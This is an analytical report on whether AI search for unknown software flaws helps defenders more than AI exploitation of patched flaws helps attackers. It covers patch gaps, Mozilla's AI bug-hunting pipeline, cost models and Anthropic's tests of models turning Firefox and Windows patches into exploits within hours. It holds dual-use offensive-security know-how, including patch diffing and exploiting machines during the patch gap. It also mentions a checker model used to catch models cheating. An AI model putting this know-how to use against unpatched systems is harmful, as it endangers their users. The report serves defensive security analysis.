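# AI exploitation of known software flaws versus AI discovery of new ones: which side gains, attackers or defenders

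## Zero-days, n-days and the time between discovery and protection

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want, such as hand over private files or run commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no publicly available fix, usually because the software's maintainers do not know about it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix, but attackers can still use it against any machine where the fix has not been installed.

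AI models can now search a program for flaws that nobody has reported (zero-days). They can also help exploit known flaws (n-days) by studying a published fix and working out how to attack machines that lack it. A common argument holds that AI search for unknown flaws mainly helps defenders, who can repair them before anyone attacks, while AI exploitation of known flaws mainly helps attackers, who only have to attack before updates are installed. Whether that is right depends largely on who learns of a flaw, when they learn of it, and how long each machine then stays exposed.

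### One flaw from start to finish

In this invented example, a web browser and the built-in software of a hospital scanner both use Larkspur, an open-source library (anyone can read its code) that opens image files. On 14 May 2016 a volunteer adds code that uses the size stated in an image file without checking it. A file with a false size can now make the library write outside the memory reserved for the picture, and nobody notices the flaw for almost nine years.

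On 3 February 2025 a researcher spots the mistake and makes a file that crashes the library. That file is a proof of concept, an input that triggers a flaw without giving anyone control. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as higher privileges or the ability to run commands. A proof of concept can be far from a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the AI developer Anthropic on flaws already fixed in the Firefox browser, and scored the two separately. A proof of concept counted if it crashed the unpatched version of Firefox's JavaScript engine but not the patched one. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach.

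Two days later the researcher reports the flaw privately to Larkspur's maintainers, the people who review, fix and release its code. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is often 90 days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which would be 6 May in this case. The maintainers reproduce the crash and request a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public list of identified flaws. The catalogue reserves the number early and publishes the entry at disclosure. According to *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), a finished entry covers the affected products and versions, the type of flaw, its cause and impact, and any available fix.

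On 3 March the maintainers add the corrected code to the project's public repository, which stores its source code and every change to it. On 21 March they release a new version and the CVE entry appears. The browser updates itself the next day. The scanner gets the fix on 19 August 2026, after its manufacturer has rebuilt and tested the software and the hospital has agreed to some downtime.

| Period | Who can know of the flaw | Status |
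|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2016 to 3 February 2025 | Nobody, or a finder who keeps quiet | Zero-day |
| 3 February to 3 March 2025 | The researcher, then the maintainers, and any independent finder | Zero-day |
| 3 to 21 March 2025 | Anyone who reads the repository | Patch gap open, but no release for users to install |
| From 21 March 2025 | Everyone | N-day on each machine until it has the update |

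Definitions of a zero-day differ slightly. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on Google's vulnerability research, defines zero-days as flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, so an attack on Larkspur after 5 February would not qualify. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an analysis for the security firm Mandiant, counted any exploitation before a patch was available, which moves the cutoff to 21 March. The later cutoff fits the user's position better, because on 10 March a Larkspur user has nothing to install, regardless of what the maintainers know.

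### When the patch gap opens

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, defines the patch gap as the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023), written for developers of Google's Chrome browser, uses the term for the preceding period, from when the fix lands in the public source code to when the fixed version ships. An attacker can use both periods, so it makes sense to define the patch gap as the whole time from when outsiders can see a fix to when a given machine runs it. For Larkspur, that is 19 days in the browser and more than 17 months in the scanner.

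Even in well-run projects, a fix can be public for weeks before it is released to users. In the Firefox sample that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days, and Firefox is fast by industry standards. Chrome's gap was usually six weeks until researchers showed in 2019 how to attack users through it, and Google then cut it to 15 days, according to The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online*. Outsiders still had time to publish two proof-of-concept exploits for flaws that had been fixed in Chrome's JavaScript engine but not yet in a Chrome release.

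Some projects try to hide that a change fixes a security flaw. According to *PatchSeeker* (2025), developers often leave security wording out of the public note that accompanies a fix, and one in four open-source projects repairs security bugs without ever announcing them. The changed code is still visible, however. In early 2023, when AI models were far weaker, Ressler told Chrome's developers not to bother disguising fixes because attackers would work around the disguise. Silvanovich now argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which leaves users with a false sense of secrecy.

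Outsiders normally can't read the code of closed-source products such as Windows before a patch is released, so the gap for these products starts on release day. An attacker can then compare the old program files with the new ones to see what changed, a technique called patch diffing.

A patch protects a device only once it is installed. Xiao and colleagues report that under Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a fleet's devices, and forced restarts come only on day 11. They consider this relatively fast. Users were slower to patch the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry worm of 2017. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), the US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years before the exploit leaked. Microsoft then released a patch, and the worm struck two months later,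 causing more than $4 billion in losses. Murphy and Stone argue that calling WannaCry a zero-day attack hides the real cause, which was users' delay in installing an existing patch.

### What AI can speed up, and for whom

Attackers and defenders find flaws in much the same way. A model first produces a candidate finding, meaning a suspected flaw, and then a person or a tool has to confirm that it is real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published evidence and concludes that AI agents could do both steps on real software without human help by mid-2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, reached that point in April 2026. Both attackers and maintainers can use this automation to find flaws faster.

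Fixing flaws is mostly defensive work. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and Lbath and colleagues date agents' ability to patch unaided to that month. They also call remediation the least measured part of the evidence. Even if a model writes a patch in minutes, maintainers may still want to review it, test it and schedule a release.

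AI probably helps defenders least with installing patches. Murphy and Stone see some promise in automatic inventories of machines and software. Their example is Equifax, the US credit reporting agency, whose staff responded within days to a warning in March 2017 but missed one old web application. Attackers entered through it in May and took records on roughly 148 million Americans. An inventory that updated itself would likely have listed the application. It would help less with equipment that is hard to take offline, such as a hospital scanner. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often; 48% blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and 47% feared downtime. Better tools might ease the staffing problem, but they would not make it possible to restart a machine that has to keep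 running. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to find unpatched machines, which Murphy and Stone expect to shorten the time that a vulnerable system stays unnoticed.

Researchers also build exploits to prove that a flaw matters, but an attacker in the patch gap gains the most from building one quickly. Xiao and colleagues gave their models roughly what an outsider would have. For Firefox, this was the public code change and the builds from before and after it. For Windows, it was the old and new program files and Microsoft's short advisory. The strongest model produced working exploits within hours. Attackers must still choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Lbath and colleagues found that the typical time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened in public records by autumn 2026.

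### Time to exploit, and why it can be negative

Time to exploit is the interval from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. If the first known attack through Larkspur comes on 28 March 2025, a week after the release, the time to exploit is 7 days. If investigators later discover that someone used the flaw on 7 March, it becomes minus 14 days. A negative value means the attack came before the disclosure or patch, usually because the attacker held the flaw as a zero-day.

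In open-source software, the attacker may also have read the fix in the repository before users could install it. An attack on 10 March comes 7 days after the fix became public but 11 days before Larkspur's release. It looks like zero-day exploitation when measured from the release, but like n-day exploitation when measured from the code change. Ressler calls this kind of attack n-day.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports Mandiant's estimate that the mean time from patch to exploitation was minus 7 days in 2025. Two flaws, one attacked 34 days before its patch and the other 20 days after, would have the same mean. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) notes that a single mean mixes two populations, because zero-days and n-days give intervals of opposite signs, and it reports negative and positive intervals separately. The mean can fall because attackers exploit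 patched flaws sooner or because zero-days make up a larger share of attacks. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives both as reasons for an earlier drop in Mandiant's average. Only faster exploitation of patched flaws would be evidence that attackers are winning the n-day race.

The date of the first attack is also uncertain, because someone has to notice the attack and publish when it happened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws, but 2,401 of those were only the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, which can be years after the first attack.

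### The asymmetry argument as two claims

The argument that AI discovery favours defenders and AI exploitation favours attackers contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The discovery claim is that AI which finds unknown flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can run it over their own code, and once they remove a flaw, no attacker can use it against the corrected version. Anthropic made a long-run version of this claim when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners. It expected defenders to come out ahead eventually, while granting that attackers might gain in the short term. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, takes a similar line for Google Cloud, with a "critical window of risk" before code becomes harder to exploit. The claim rests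 on two assumptions:

- Defenders search first. Silvanovich warns that there is no guarantee of this, and that language models make it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, find the same bug.
- Fixes follow findings. If Larkspur's maintainers had never got round to the researcher's report, the flaw would have stayed a zero-day, with more people aware of it than before.

The exploitation claim is that AI which turns published fixes into exploits helps attackers more than defenders. The fix shows where to look, and the attacker needs only the machines that have not installed it. Google's threat analysts, whom Greig quotes, think it possible that attackers find this easier than discovering new zero-days. This claim has its own assumptions:

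- Users install fixes slowly. If every machine updated within an hour, an exploit that took two hours to build would have no targets. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.
- Scarce skill held attackers back. Xiao and colleagues describe exploit development as historically the step most constrained by a shortage of reverse engineers. Murphy and Stone agree that trained attackers were few, but they name other brakes as well: many firms were not worth the effort, and attackers feared arrest. The more those brakes mattered, the less cheap exploits alone would change (though Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken them too).

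Slow installation also weakens the claim that AI discovery favors defenders. When a defender finds a flaw in software already in use, releasing a fix opens a patch gap on every machine still running the old version. The claim is strongest for flaws that developers catch before the code ships, because attackers have no installed copies to target.

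## The case that AI discovery helps defenders

Anthropic published the best-known version of this argument on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They still predicted that, once security reaches a new equilibrium, "powerful language models will benefit defenders more than attackers".

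Carlini and colleagues cite the precedent of fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. Attackers used large-scale fuzzers to find flaws faster, as people had feared when the tools first appeared, but fuzzing also became a standard defensive tool. The OSS-Fuzz project now runs it on key open-source software. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course, with developers eventually using them to fix bugs before new code ships. They warn that the period before then may be "tumultuous" and that attackers could gain from it if AI companies release models carelessly.

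The analogy with fuzzers is imperfect. A fuzzer produces a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack, while Mythos Preview can often do both steps.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made a stronger claim than Anthropic after trying the model on its own code. It wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

### Why owning the code helps

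Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one bug and could spend months of expert time finding it, while defenders had to worry about every bug in a browser too big to check completely. Fuzzers reach some parts of the code much better than others, and finding the remaining bugs took scarce experts who could reason through the source. In Mozilla's view, machine search is now cheap enough for defenders to look everywhere, which removes the attackers' advantage. Mozilla had found no type of bug that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't.

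Attackers can run models too, so AI discovery favors defenders only if the same tool is worth more to the software's owner. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, list what maintainers have and outside attackers lack: full build systems, test suites, knowledge of how people deploy the software, and the authority to ship a fix. For closed-source products, the owner also has the source code.

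The owner can also search earlier. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the Firefox code, before any user runs it. In the Larkspur example, a scan like that on 14 May 2016 might have caught the volunteer's mistake the same day and kept it out of both the browser and the hospital scanner. A fix also protects every copy that receives it, and an attacker's secret flaw loses its value once someone else finds and repairs it.

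Sometimes a software maker can block a whole family of attacks with one change. Outside researchers had reported to Mozilla several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines each website's code to its own restricted process. These attacks tampered with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla then froze the prototypes by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many failed attempts by the model to escape this way.

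Owners also need less from each finding. A crash usually justifies a repair, while an attacker needs a working exploit, and often several that work together. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploit bugs it had found in Firefox. Two attempts worked, both in a test setup without the sandbox. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that finding bugs was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them and that defenders therefore had the advantage, though it doubted this would last.

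The models' weakness at exploitation lasted about a month. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, again without the sandbox, the model produced 181 working exploits. So the case for defenders can't depend on models being bad at exploitation. Software owners can still fix a flaw without writing an exploit, but this saves them less work as exploits become easier to write.

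### What the models found in Firefox

Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox is the best-documented test of whether AI discovery helps defenders. Anthropic chose the browser because it is complex and already heavily tested. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in the JavaScript engine. By the time Anthropic's staff had confirmed and filed it, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the staff to submit all the crashes in bulk without validating each one, even if they weren't sure it had security implications.

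Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 as high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 described security vulnerabilities. The other 90 were also real bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes them as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, developers had already fixed most of them. Some were assertion failures, where a program's internal check on itself fails, and others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Carlini and colleagues go furthest, calling all 112 true positives. Pesoli and colleagues treat 19.6% (22 of 112) as the precision of the search, which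 is misleading. It is the share of real bugs that mattered for security, in a batch that Mozilla had asked Anthropic not to filter. Mozilla still had the work of looking at about five reports for each vulnerability.

Mythos Preview then found far more in the same browser. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that the model had identified. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, against roughly 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the total, splitting the last 111 "roughly in third":

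| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

By this count, AI models in Mozilla's pipeline found about 345 of the 423 flaws, or four in five. The other 78 or so alone would have made April about three times as busy as a normal month in 2025, partly because outside reports had also risen sharply.

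Some observers doubted the figure of 271 bugs. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* counted only 25 CVE entries credited to Anthropic across two sets of Firefox advisories and noted that nearly all were in memory-handling code, which fuzzers had tested for a decade. Mozilla explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff, so three CVE entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs (the 271, plus others its staff found by different means). It also published twelve of the underlying bug reports much earlier than usual. They include several sandbox escapes and a 20-year-old bug, so the objection that the model only repeated what fuzzers do looks weak.

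Severity is a better reason for caution. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug "high" based on crash symptoms and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm that an attacker could use it. All 271 were worth fixing, but most of the high-rated bugs would not be enough to compromise Firefox alone, because an attacker who takes over a website's process still has to escape the sandbox.

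### The pipeline around the model

Mozilla had tried AI code review before, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which read code and guessed at flaws. It gave up on scaling this approach because there were too many false positives. Mozilla later used newer models and built a harness, a program that gives a model a task and tools and lets it test its own guesses.

In outline, the harness begins each run by starting a temporary virtual machine with a copy of Firefox and assigning the model one file. The prompt essentially tells the model that the file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model forms a theory, writes an input and runs it against a build of Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. If the program doesn't stop, the model keeps working. According to Techzine, a second language model evaluates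 the results. The system saves any finding to a database and destroys the virtual machine.

For sandbox escapes, the model may also change Firefox's code, but only the part that runs inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over a website's process.

The crash test leaves little doubt about whether a reported bug is real. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that the team had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total (*What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*). Most occurred because the model changed a precondition, such as by switching on a setting meant only for testing. Mozilla updated the harness after each false positive.

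This works best for memory errors, where the program either triggers an AddressSanitizer report or doesn't. Pesoli and colleagues point out that many logic bugs have no equivalent signal. If a web application lets one customer see another's invoices, nothing crashes, and confirming the bug requires knowing who was supposed to have access to which invoices. Mozilla's very low false-positive count probably wouldn't carry over to flaws like that.

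The ordinary work after discovery consists of removing duplicates, rating severity, writing and reviewing the patch, testing it and getting it into a release. Mozilla considers this part specific to each project. Its engineers had to adjust it repeatedly while the bugs were coming in, but switching to a better model was trivial once the pipeline existed.

### Do flaws run out?

Finding and fixing flaws makes users safer only if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. In 2014, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Dan Geer, another security researcher, took up the question in a keynote at that year's Black Hat conference. He argued that removing one flaw from a program that has six is a real improvement, but removing one from a program that has six thousand has no detectable value.

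Eric Rescorla had already used public vulnerability records to look for signs that repairs deplete the supply of flaws, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest that repairs had barely reduced the supply. But in *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that reports of its oldest flaws were becoming rarer. The decline was slow, with half of those flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years.

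Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD offers a check on that result. The model found a flaw in networking code from 1998 that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. This suggests that reports of old flaws became rarer in the early 2000s at least partly because people had found the ones they were able to find. An expert with a fuzzer may find almost nothing more in code where a new model can still find many flaws.

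Firefox shows the same pattern. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and within weeks Mythos Preview had found 271 more bugs. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its specialised security model had found 81 more vulnerabilities.

The number of bugs fixed in each Firefox release may have fallen from its peak, which could be a sign that undiscovered bugs are running low. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, fixed 167 CVEs, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, where it used to group them. The fair comparison is therefore with the 316 bugs behind the grouped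 entries for Firefox 150 in April, and October's figure is about half of that. But Mozilla also moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release has had less time to accumulate fixes. The count also remains far above the 2025 level after six months of intensive searching.

This evidence doesn't show whether there are fewer flaws left to find or whether search effort has changed. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws, compared with Mythos Preview's 271, which could mean that fewer remained or that OpenAI searched less. Developers also keep adding new code, which may contain new flaws. A better test would run one model with a fixed budget on every release and check whether it finds fewer flaws each time.

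Defenders may need to remove only the flaws that attackers' tools can find, as long as they do so before attackers find them. If Mozilla has searched for flaws with a model at least as good as any its attackers have, then until a better model appears, those attackers can't find most of the flaws that remain. On this view, who gets each new model first matters more than the total number of flaws.

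Mozilla also expects the improvement in models to reach a limit. Elite human researchers could have found every bug it saw from Mythos Preview, and it reasons that software built for humans to understand can't contain endlessly strange flaws, so "the defects are finite." But it adds in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

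### What a fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. Their main point is that a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and an accepted fix are different products with different costs. They divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

- *G*, generating candidate findings (mainly the model's running costs)
- *V*, validating them and removing duplicates
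- *I*, proving how much damage a flaw could do, where that is needed to set priorities
- *R*, preparing the repair, including tests and a patch
- *T*, the maintainers' work of prioritising, reviewing and releasing it

If a campaign yields *N* candidates and a share *s* of them turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities, then:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) ÷ (*N* × *s*)

The formula leaves out *I* because a maintainer can fix a flaw without proving that it is exploitable, as Mozilla usually does.

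Anthropic's OpenBSD search took 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the remote-crash flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of finding it should include the other 999 runs. The search produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues take this to mean 24 to 48, which puts the cost at no more than about $417 to $833 per finding.

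Going from there to an accepted fix requires assumptions. Take 36 findings, which come to $556 each if the search cost the full $20,000. Suppose an expert at $175 an hour needs one hour to validate each finding (both figures are within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use), adding $6,300. Suppose also that writing, reviewing and releasing each fix takes eight hours at the same rate, or $1,400. The eight hours are invented. The result then depends heavily on how many findings are genuine vulnerabilities:

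| Accepted findings | Total cost | Cost per accepted fix | Model's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 36 | $76,700 | $2,131 | 26% |
| 18 of 36 | $51,500 | $2,861 | 39% |
| 7 of 36 | $36,100 | $5,157 | 55% |

The bottom row uses roughly the Firefox share of 22 in 112. In the top row, where the search works best, three quarters of the money pays for people's time, and halving the price of the model would save only about 13%. This matches the prediction by Pesoli and colleagues that as candidate flaws get cheaper to find, the scarce resource becomes the time of the people who check them, patch the software and release the fixes.

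Even the highest of these figures is small next to the price of a good exploit. In 2024, one broker advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day, according to press reports that Pesoli and colleagues cite. The comparison is loose, because the broker was paying for a reliable, secret attack rather than a bug report. But that difference also supports the case for defenders, who can use a $500 finding more or less directly, while an attacker still has to pay for the work of turning it into access.

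### Automatic patching

If people's time is the main constraint, the next step is to have AI write the patches too. The largest controlled test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help on open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted 70 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

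The planted flaws are a limitation, since the organisers knew them in advance and could score the answers. However, the systems also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them.

In July 2025 Google announced that its threat analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database library built into a vast number of programs. Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, identified the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it before the attack began. This is probably the clearest public case of AI discovery stopping attackers from using a zero-day they already had. The following month Google reported the first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Another Google agent, CodeMender, fixes flaws.

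A patch can pass its tests and still be bad. Anthropic recommends that a patching agent check at least that the original input no longer triggers the bug and that the program's existing tests still pass. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that a patch meeting both conditions is ready to merge, and it advises maintainers to review the patch as closely as any outsider's code. In the cost model, automatic patching reduces *R* a lot and *T* much less.

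### Is Mozilla a special case?

Mozilla could act on 271 findings because it had enough people. More than 100 contributed code, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla also had years of fuzzing infrastructure to build on, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave it their models for free, as 何 (2026) reported in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. The work still displaced other things, and by November 2026 the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. 何 also reported that Google, which has plenty of engineers too, fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June.

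Most open-source projects are more like Larkspur. Pesoli and colleagues note that maintainers of these projects often triage reports on their nights and weekends. A wrong report can take nearly as much work as a right one, because someone still has to reconstruct the code path and try to reproduce the problem.

The best reply is that whoever runs the search can take on much of this work. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies which depend on a library pay for *G*, *V* and *R* themselves and give the maintainer a confirmed flaw with a test and a candidate patch. Firefox's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because they included tests, candidate patches and detailed proofs of concept. OpenAI also sent suggested fixes with its 81 findings. A small library has much less code to search than a browser, so its backlog may also be shorter.

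But someone with authority over the code still has to review and release each fix, and outsiders can't easily do that for them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most severe ones before reporting them.

Users then have to install the patch. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition about as well as any software does, because it updates itself on most computers, but the hospital scanner, with its 17-month patch gap, does not meet it.

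## The case that AI exploitation of disclosed flaws helps attackers

During the 17 months in which the hospital scanner lacked the Larkspur fix, an attacker would not have had to discover the flaw. The fix adds a check that compares the size stated in an image file with the memory reserved for the picture, so any competent reader can infer that the old version never made the comparison. The attacker would still have had to build a file that reaches this code with a false size, and then turn the crash into a working attack. But an attacker with the fix can test the file on both versions, which someone hunting for zero-days cannot do, and a file that crashes only the old version has almost certainly hit the right bug.

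*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much having the patched version of a program helps an AI agent find and exploit the flaw. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 twenty flawed programs as compiled files, without source code or any description of the flaw. With only the vulnerable version, the model triggered 11 of the flaws and exploited two. With the patched version as well, it triggered 18 and exploited five, at a slightly lower average cost. The difference in exploits could be luck in a sample of twenty. But the researchers also read the logs of all 26 successful exploits in their wider study, and in 17 of them, comparing the two versions had led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In four others, GPT-5.6 decided that the patched bug was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version.

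### How long exploits took before AI

Attackers have compared old and new versions of programs for decades, and David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that some of the work could be automated. The work mostly remained slow and specialised, especially on compiled programs, which lack the variable names and comments that make source code readable. Xiao and colleagues argue that the shortage of people who could do it gave defenders weeks to install updates. They note that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks, and that 16 of 25 flaws in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit.

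Only the Citrix example is good evidence. WannaCry's exploit had leaked from the NSA, so the 59 days don't show how long it would have taken to develop one from the patch.

The Mandiant figure seems to be reversed. Metrick and colleagues studied 60 flaws and found that attackers first exploited 25 of them (42%) after the patch. Attackers exploited 12% within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. As shares of all 60 flaws, those are 7 and 9 flaws, so attackers exploited 16 of the 25 within a month and took longer than that for only nine.

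These figures also record when someone first noticed an attack, which can be well after an exploit was built. An attacker might finish an exploit in two days and wait a month to use it, or might wait for someone else to publish one. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws for which the first apparent attacks came within two days of someone publishing a proof of concept or exploit, which fits the idea that the skill to build exploits was scarce. Mandiant's later analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023 found no consistent link between the publication of exploit code and the start of attacks, according to Help Net Security.

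Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, whom Murphy and Stone cite, provide better evidence. In 2017 they estimated that it took about three weeks on average to get from a vulnerability to a working exploit. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to the flaws they used and found that 23% had appeared within a week of the patch and 50% within a month. So "weeks" is a reasonable summary of how long exploits took before AI, though many appeared sooner.

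Before 2026, AI had already begun to shorten the time needed to exploit disclosed flaws, at least for easier targets. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5 and commercial scanners exploited none. One of the Murphy and Stone paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the projects' code histories. Browsers and operating systems are much harder to exploit because their makers have spent years adding defences against this kind of attack.

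### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

For the Firefox half of their study, Xiao and colleagues used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, the most common entry point for attacks on browsers. Each model got the code change, the two builds, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating. It had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. The researchers withheld the advisory and the original bug report. They also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each fix, because such a test can be close to a proof of concept. Each of the six models had three attempts at every flaw, with up to three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

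For 14 of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash in the unpatched engine that did not occur in the patched one. The first crash took about 12 minutes, 13 of the 14 took 40 minutes or less, and the last took roughly three hours. In a second stage, the models started from a working crash and tried to read the secret file. Mythos Preview did this for eight flaws in roughly 12 hours, counting both stages, and had its first exploit in just under an hour. The median gap between a public fix and its release was 19 days, so an attacker with this model could have had an exploit more than two weeks before most users could install the fix.

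The Windows half used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft had patched them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no source code, but they got the program files, Microsoft's advisory, a reconstruction of the old code made by the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra, and a list of the functions that had changed. They could test their code on a live virtual machine. An input counted as a proof of concept if it crashed the machine, and as an exploit if it raised an ordinary user's account to SYSTEM, which has full control of the computer. The researchers recompiled every submission and ran it on a fresh machine, and a separate model checked for cheating.

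Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. It used eight of them to gain full control, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

| | Firefox engine (18 fixes) | Windows kernel (21 fixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, crashes | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview, exploits | 8 | 8 |
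| Mythos Preview, time to eighth exploit | about 12 hours | about 18 hours |
| Opus 4.8, crashes | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, exploits | 2 | 0 |

The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. The article also reported that the model could build working exploits "within hours, or even minutes", though "minutes" applies only to crashes.

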